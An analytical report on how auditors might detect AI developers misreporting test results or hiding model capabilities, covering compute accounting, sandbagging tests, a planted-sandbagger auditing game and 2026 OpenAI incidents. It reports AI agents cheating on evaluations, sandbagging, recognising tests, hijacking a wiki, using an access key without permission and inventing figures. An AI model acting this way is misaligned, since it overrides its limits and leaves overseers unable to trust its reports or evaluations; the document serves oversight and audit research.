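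A narrow task can limit testers as much as a short deadline. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. This was a reasonable choice, since many of the key events happened that week. OpenAI published its own 37-page report covering the days before and after, but readers had to rely on the company's account for those days. An assessor would ask whether the reviewers had wanted a longer period and what OpenAI had told them.

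#### Departures from a safety team

People leave every company, so an assessor has to compare departures with normal turnover. Suppose a safety team has 40 members and usually loses eight a year, or two a quarter. If people leave independently, six or more will leave in a given quarter only about 1.7% of the time. But an assessor who watches five such teams for a year sees 20 quarters, and has about a 28% chance of seeing at least one with six or more departures by chance.

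Employees also leave in groups for ordinary reasons, such as a rival hiring a whole team, so the reasons they give in confidence are better evidence than the number who leave. An exit agreement that forbids them to discuss safety problems is more suspicious than one that protects only technical secrets.

As in an audit, signs that share a cause should count as one sign. For example, a race to release a model before a rival could shorten outside testing, prompt a hurried policy change and drive away safety staff who object to the rush.

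### Accounting for computing power

Nuclear inspectors learned to account for the inputs a hidden programme needs. For an AI model, the most obvious input is computing power. An inspector could add up the hours a developer's chips were available, subtract every declared use, and ask the developer to explain the remainder. The figures below are for an invented developer with 100,000 chips over 90 days.

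| | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Available (100,000 × 24 × 90) | 216 |
| Serving customers | 110 |
| Training disclosed models | 50 |
| Smaller experiments | 30 |
| Idle or under repair | 15 |
| Unexplained | 11 |

The unexplained 11 million chip-hours are about 5% of the total, equal to roughly 5,100 chips running for the whole period. If the developer's latest public model took 60 million chip-hours to train, the gap is too small for another model of that size trained in the same way, but it could cover a good deal of extra training for an existing one. The gap could also be a bookkeeping error. If the developer's records are accurate only to within 3% of the total, they could be off by about 6.5 million chip-hours, more than half the gap.

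Inspectors also need to check the declared uses, since a developer could record a secret training run under "smaller experiments". They could choose some of those experiments at random and ask for their code and results. Companies that rent chips to the developer or supply its electricity have their own records of total use, which can reveal undeclared chips but may not show what the chips were doing.

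Auditors can already do a rough version of this check using public statements. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for misbehaviour by its agents, using around 7,000 dedicated chips. That comes to at least about $3 per chip per hour (500,000 ÷ 168,000), which an auditor could compare with rental prices. Kwon also told the Australian inquiry that a "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's computing power went towards making its models behave as intended. That figure is too vague for an inspector to use, because in the example above the difference between 10% and 15% is about 11 million chip-hours, as much as the entire unexplained gap.

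Even perfect accounts of computing power would miss many concealed capabilities, because a developer may disclose a model but not everything it can do, and discovering an undisclosed ability may take very little computing power. Accounting is therefore best for finding undisclosed models, while the other signs and direct tests have to cover what disclosed models can do.

### Signs that a model is underperforming

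Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test it could pass, is hard to establish because a low score can also come from weak elicitation or a real lack of ability. To detect it, an assessor has to look for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour.

One sign is an ability that appears only under some prompts. Suppose a model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly when the prompt presents them as practice problems, but only 35% when the prompt adds that a high score will delay the model's release. Chance would almost never produce a gap this large, but refusals might, because a model trained to avoid dangerous subjects may decline more questions when the prompt mentions danger. An assessor should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers. The assessor can also repeat the comparison with harmless questions, such as ones about geography. If the score still drops,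 safety training is a much less likely explanation.

Other differences between prompts are much weaker evidence. For example, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the test software, but nothing suggested that the model had been holding back. An assessor should therefore keep the tools, format and number of attempts the same, and change only what the prompt implies about the purpose of the test.

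A score well below chance is also suspicious. On 100 questions with four possible answers each, a model guessing at random would get about 25 right. It would get ten or fewer only about once in 7,000 tests, so a score that low suggests that something is steering the model away from correct answers. The model may be recognizing the correct answers and avoiding them, or the answer key may be wrong. Giving the model an easy test in the same format would expose many formatting and marking errors. A score of 25 is no reassurance, because it could come from a model that can't answer the questions or from one that is hiding its ability.

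The third indicator is a mismatch between a model's performance in tests and in ordinary work. If a model fails to find simple software flaws in a test but regularly finds harder ones for the company's engineers, either the test score is wrong or the engineers are doing more of the work than they think. An assessor can find out which by giving the model problems from the engineers' logs to solve without help. This is one reason records of internal use would be valuable even at an honest developer.

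#### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's written chain of thought may mention the test or the consequences of a high score. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for this kind of evidence. One of its seven categories of risky behaviour is evaluation gaming, the strategic manipulation of performance in safety tests. The system generated more than 1,000 realistic scenarios that never mention a test. Each comes with two lists of signs, 10 to 15 for the visible answer and 8 to 12 for the reasoning. A sign in the reasoning might be that the model compares what an evaluator expects with what it plans to do.

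The team at Amazon tried the scenarios on 11 downloadable models from six families. The system detected risky behaviour in about 14% to 73% of scenarios, depending on the model. These figures include deception, sabotage and other behaviour as well as evaluation gaming, so they do not measure how often models sandbag. The signs distinguish between models, but checking whether they are correct would require testing them on models whose true abilities the researchers know.

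The scoring also has a weakness familiar from fraud checklists. Kumarage and colleagues gave direct evidence, such as a lie, a weight of 1.0, and weak evidence a weight of 0.7 to 0.75. If an assessor added these weights, two weak signs would count for more than one lie. The weights would probably be much further apart if they were based on how much more often each sign appears in models known to underperform than in other models.

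A model's written reasoning can be misleading. The model may write that a question looks like a test and still answer as well as it can, or it may leave out what determined its answer. Kumarage and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by making their scenarios hard enough that a model needs to reason in writing to solve them, because earlier research had found such reasoning to be more faithful.

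Newer models did much better than older ones in the same families. They may have become safer, but Kumarage and colleagues suggest that they may instead be better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of the scenarios it treats as real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 15%. If a later version recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 3%, although its behaviour in real situations has not changed.

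There is already evidence that models can manipulate tests to raise their scores. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents turned a wiki site into a message board where they shared tips for cheating on the company's evaluation tasks. This does not show that a model would also cheat to lower its score, but it does mean that a developer cannot assume its model will make an honest effort on every test. An unexpectedly low score on a dangerous task therefore deserves a second test in a different form.

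## Testing the AI lists against known and planted cases

Nobody has yet tested whether the two AI lists, one with ten signs of misreported results and the other with six signs of hidden capabilities, would catch more problems than they miss. The evidence comes from public cases from 2026, which are too few to give a reliable hit rate, and from experiments in which researchers plant a problem for others to find. In the main experiment, a skilled team caught one of the two planted problems and wrongly suspected most of the honest models.

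### A fair test on the cases of 2026

A test of either list on real cases would have four steps:

1. Write down the signs using only cases that came to light by the end of 2025, and decide how many ticks count as a flag.
2. List every major model that the leading developers released in 2026, whether or not anyone later found a problem. A hidden capability may have no release date, so for the second list use each developer in each quarter.
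3. For each entry, collect only what outsiders could see at the time, for example from archived web pages. For a known problem, stop on the day before it came to light.
4. Have two assessors complete the list separately, then count hits, misses and false alarms.

The first step shortens both lists, because testing a sign on the case it came from would guarantee a match. It removes four of the ten signs of misreported results, which come from the launch of OpenAI's Astra in September 2026, and the sign about late incident reports, which comes from the Medicare breach. The third step removes more, because outsiders can't see a developer's chip logs or what its staff use a model for. Only three signs of hidden capabilities remain: rewritten danger thresholds, limits on outside testers, and departures from safety teams.

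A 2026 case shows how much an assessment depends on who makes it. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, Reuters revealed in early September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring. OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it. The company later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

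The day before that story, an assessor might have found one sign. In late August, METR and Redwood Research had published their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had limited the investigation to a single week of events. A lenient assessor would count this as a hit for "outside testers get a narrow task", while a strict one would count a miss because the limit concerned a different incident and had a good reason. Both readings are defensible, so the scoring rule has to be set before anyone looks at the cases.

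The first list's hit rate can't be calculated because there are no confirmed cases to test it against. The closest thing to a misreported result in 2026 is the set of changes to Astra's launch scores, but nobody has shown that those changes were meant to mislead or that the final figures are wrong.

### How the cases came to light

The table sorts the main 2026 cases by who first made them public. The cases are a mix of agent misbehaviour, test results and delayed reports, and few involve proven concealment.

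| Who revealed it | Case | What OpenAI had done |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Attack on Hugging Face in July | Learned of it from Hugging Face, by its own account |
| Press | Hijacking of the German wiki | Knew, but did not disclose it |
| Press | Changes to Astra's launch scores | Changed the scores without a public explanation |
| Other third parties | Intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages | Acknowledged it only after others had reported it |
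| Outside tester | GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating on METR's tasks | Gave METR access and approved its post |
| OpenAI | Breach of Australia's Medicare portal | Told the agency about 29 days after documenting it |
| OpenAI | Six cases of model misbehaviour, published in September | Had known of several since May |
| State investigators | More than 80 losses of control over agents | Had publicly reported 27 |

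Many of the cases come from OpenAI's own reports, partly because it published six at once. But the victim revealed the most serious attack. A developer's willingness to report small incidents is therefore weak evidence that it would report, or even notice, a large one.

The six September cases also show that a developer can be slow to report problems it finds in its own models. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists several that OpenAI discovered on 25 May, almost four months before it published them. In one of these, a model used an access key without permission and then invented the figures it had failed to find.

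OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for disclosing incidents. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* lists six business days for a case that is ready to disclose and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. More complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, can take longer. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been one of these, so the firm deadlines do not cover the kind of incident in which outsiders most need a quick warning.

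The last row comes from a lawsuit that California filed on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint also says that the company publicly reported only 27 of them. If so, the public knew of at most about a third of the incidents, which happens to be close to the share of corporate misconduct that Dyck and colleagues estimated comes to light.

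These are unproven allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 are OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and a company that does not publish a trivial incident is not necessarily hiding it. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that it had engaged constructively with the state and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

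If the full set of incidents came out in court, researchers could test whether a list that works on the cases that were already public also works on the rest. The misconduct at Arthur Andersen's former clients allows the same kind of test.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a list flags six of nine known problems. Its hit rate is 67%, but a list that flagged each problem by coin toss would flag six or more about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 30% to 93%, so the list might miss most problems or catch nearly all of them.

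With only nine cases, a list would have to flag at least eight for the interval to exclude 50%. If a list flagged two-thirds of the cases, the same exact method would require about 42 cases, with 28 of them flagged. Even then, a list with a true hit rate of two-thirds would reach 28 only about half the time, because chance could easily produce 26 or 27. Researchers would need about 70 cases for an 80% chance of excluding 50%.

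The false-alarm rate is just as uncertain. If a list flags two of ten releases that have no known problem, the interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

These calculations also assume that the cases are independent, but every case in the table concerns OpenAI. An assessor who flagged OpenAI for the whole year because of one sign, such as limits on outside testers, could score a hit on every case. Researchers would therefore learn much less about the list from 80 incidents at one company than from 80 spread across many developers.

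### Planted sandbaggers

Researchers who plant a problem know the right answer, so they can count misses and false alarms without waiting for a real case to come to light. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, using AI models that deliberately underperform. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

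A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two of them to do badly on some tests unless the input contained a secret password. The password had to raise each model's score by at least ten percentage points on at least one test, to prove that the model could do better. The other three models were not trained to do badly, but the red team gave them odd features to attract suspicion.

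A blue team of the same size received the models and their test scores and had to decide which models were sandbagging on which tests. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models on up to 16 worked examples of each test.

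| Model | What the red team had built | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Imitates a much weaker model on many tests | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Does badly on hacking tasks when the list of tools has its usual indentation | Caught | Missed |
| Baobab | Honest, but overuses double negatives | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes changes language while reasoning | Wrongly flagged | Cleared |
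| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look like a large one | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged |

The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase. It also wrongly flagged all three honest models in the first phase and two of them in the second. Only one of its four flags in the first phase was right (25%), whereas picking a model at random would have been right 40% of the time. After the first phase, the team wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the sandbagger it had missed.

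The one early success was also weaker than it looks. The team estimated a 75% chance that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking tasks, after a change of prompt raised Oak's score by eight points. But it estimated a 92% chance that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test, where Oak was in fact doing its best.

Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models, including five from an easier practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates. In the practice round, the blue team also missed one of the two sandbaggers. But the results do show how specific warning signs can fail. Cedar had learned to copy the mistakes of a real weaker model, so its wrong answers looked honest and its scores were not suspiciously low. Yew looked like a large model with a poor score, which would naturally raise suspicion, but it was actually a small model.

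#### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

Training worked better than looking for signs. Each sandbagger showed its full ability after the researchers trained it on a single correct answer to a test question. The blue team ran out of time to try this on the hacking tasks, where training would probably have exposed Oak. Honest models sometimes improved too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back.

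Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this training to remove possible sandbagging before they measure a dangerous capability. The assessor then doesn't have to establish whether the model was hiding anything, but does need permission to train it, which outside testers with ordinary access don't have. The assessor also needs correct answers to the test in question, because training on a different kind of test did not work.

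#### Whether planted cases are easier or harder than real ones

Some features of the game made detection harder than it might be in practice. The red team chose the tests and the distracting habits to defeat the blue team. It also directly trained the models to underperform, so they could do so without written reasoning, and the blue team couldn't catch them by reading their chain of thought. A present-day model that sandbagged without being trained to might well write down its plan there.

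Other features also made detection easier. The blue team knew it was looking for sandbagging and had the complete model files. The tests had clear right answers, whereas poor work on an open-ended research project is harder to recognise. Training may also remove sandbagging more easily from password-locked models than from a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals and resists the training.

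The game also provides little evidence about dishonest companies, because the red team planted the problem in a model and nobody deleted a test result or gave the blue team a false explanation. Researchers could plant that kind of deception too. They could take the records of real tests and write an accurate system card for half of them and a misleading one for the rest, for instance by presenting the best of 50 attempts as typical. Assessors would apply the list to the cards. If the list catches two-thirds of misleading cards, a test with about 70 of them would have a good chance of showing that its hit rate is above 50%.

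Some of the people writing the misleading system cards should not see the list. If half of them saw it, comparing the two groups' cards would show how much less effective the list is when developers know what is on it. The exercise would still cover only what appears in documents. It could not show how often real developers mislead, or whether a list would find a model that has no system card.

### What auditors can detect at each level

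The blue team's access in the first phase resembles a fairly generous version of what outside evaluators get. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of AI developers and describe what an auditor could and could not detect at each.

| Level | Length and access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks; use of several model versions and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; any intentional concealment |
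| 2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, records of decisions and interviews across departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of favourable results | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties |
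| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the first level, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. They can still use a checklist to raise questions, but they often lack the outside evidence to answer them. An auditor who reports "no evidence of dangerous capabilities" after a few weeks of testing may be right about the tests but unaware of a result that managers withheld.

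The two lists need different levels of auditing. At the second level, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations and read its test logs, which would settle many signs of misreported results. They also confirm that the model they tested is the one the company deployed, which would have exposed the switch of versions in the Llama 4 case. Hidden capabilities mostly need the third level, where auditors can account for computing power and read internal messages about safety. Sandbagging falls in between, since Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to start investigating it at the second level, using access to the model's internals.

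Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Second-level audits of six leading developers would therefore cost at least about $6 million, which is little enough to audit all six without using a checklist to choose among them. The checklist is more useful within each audit, for deciding which of a company's many models, tests and decisions to sample.

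The main obstacle to the higher levels is readiness. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the second level could be achievable by mid-2026, the third possibly by early 2027 and the fourth possibly by late 2027, if investment began soon. In the meantime, they recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. A refusal would then be a warning sign with a consequence, as it already is in financial auditing.

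### Evaluators inside the company

Developers have begun to let in outside evaluators, partly because of a political promise. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, leading developers agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the accord is voluntary, so a developer that chose a narrow or late audit would face no legal penalty under it.

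OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had gone further on 12 September by endorsing "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the accord.

The table compares the terms of several reviews, including a pilot that METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI in the summer. The pilot's details come from The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The terms for Apollo and Transluce come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the organisations' announcements.

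| Review | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood pilot | 21 July to 11 August | One researcher each, accompanied on site; internal code, documents and some technical staff | Full report to OpenAI, broad summary to the public; OpenAI could redact |
| Apollo Research | Four months, team of six | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may remove confidential details, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
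| Transluce | Six weeks | Selected models and OpenAI's tests of their behaviour after training | No public results about models that only OpenAI uses |

These reviews give outsiders much more than a system card does. For example, Apollo's staff can examine unreleased models and the records of how OpenAI trained them. But each review has a scope agreed in advance. A company has most reason to mislead about whether it follows its own safety practices and commitments, and thezvi objects that none of the four new reviews checks this for OpenAI.

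Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training and share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers. This may well make the models safer, but it is more like contract work than an audit.

#### Who may publish

A reader needs to know whether a company removed anything important. METR addressed this in one sentence of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted information important to the report's conclusions. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, so a reader of that summary can't tell whether the missing parts were trade secrets or the most worrying findings.

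Other reviews leave the company with even more control, as when OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Such terms have an innocent reason, since evaluators see confidential information and The Straits Times reports that developers fear they could take it to rivals. Money is a smaller concern in METR's case. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no payment for reviewing companies, although they have given it access to models and free use of them. A company can withdraw that access, so an evaluator that depends on it has some reason to avoid a quarrel with the company.

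Apollo's terms suggest a workable compromise. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so the public would at least know that something was missing. A checklist could include such refusals as a warning sign. The innocent explanation would be that the information is a trade secret, and a regulator could settle the question by reading it confidentially.

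### Employees who speak out

Tips from employees expose many corporate frauds, but none of the AI cases in the table became public through a named employee. Reuters may, however, have had inside sources for its report on the German wiki.

Resignations are difficult to use as evidence, as the best-known departure of the autumn shows. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, claiming that people in the industry had good reason to believe AI could end humanity by the end of the decade. Financial Express reports that his exit prompted other former employees to explain their own resignations. His warning was about the whole industry and did not identify a test result or capability that Anthropic had concealed, so flagging Anthropic because of it would not point to a specific problem.

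The dismissals at OpenAI are closer to the subject of the list. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, two days after signing the White House accord. According to Koch, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three deny acting outside their jobs. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

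Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they have a clear position in the dispute. The public evidence does not settle it, but message logs and the researchers' written duties might. If the researchers shared only what their jobs required, their dismissals would be a strong warning sign, since Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. If they passed on unrelated secrets, even an honest company might have fired them. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

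The terms for the new evaluators add to this problem. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. Evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such arrangements, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

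An evaluator who can talk only to approved staff is much like a nuclear inspector who can visit only declared sites. The approved employees may be honest and still not know about a test that another team cancelled. OpenAI could protect its secrets by restricting what evaluators may take away or publish, while letting any employee speak to them in confidence.
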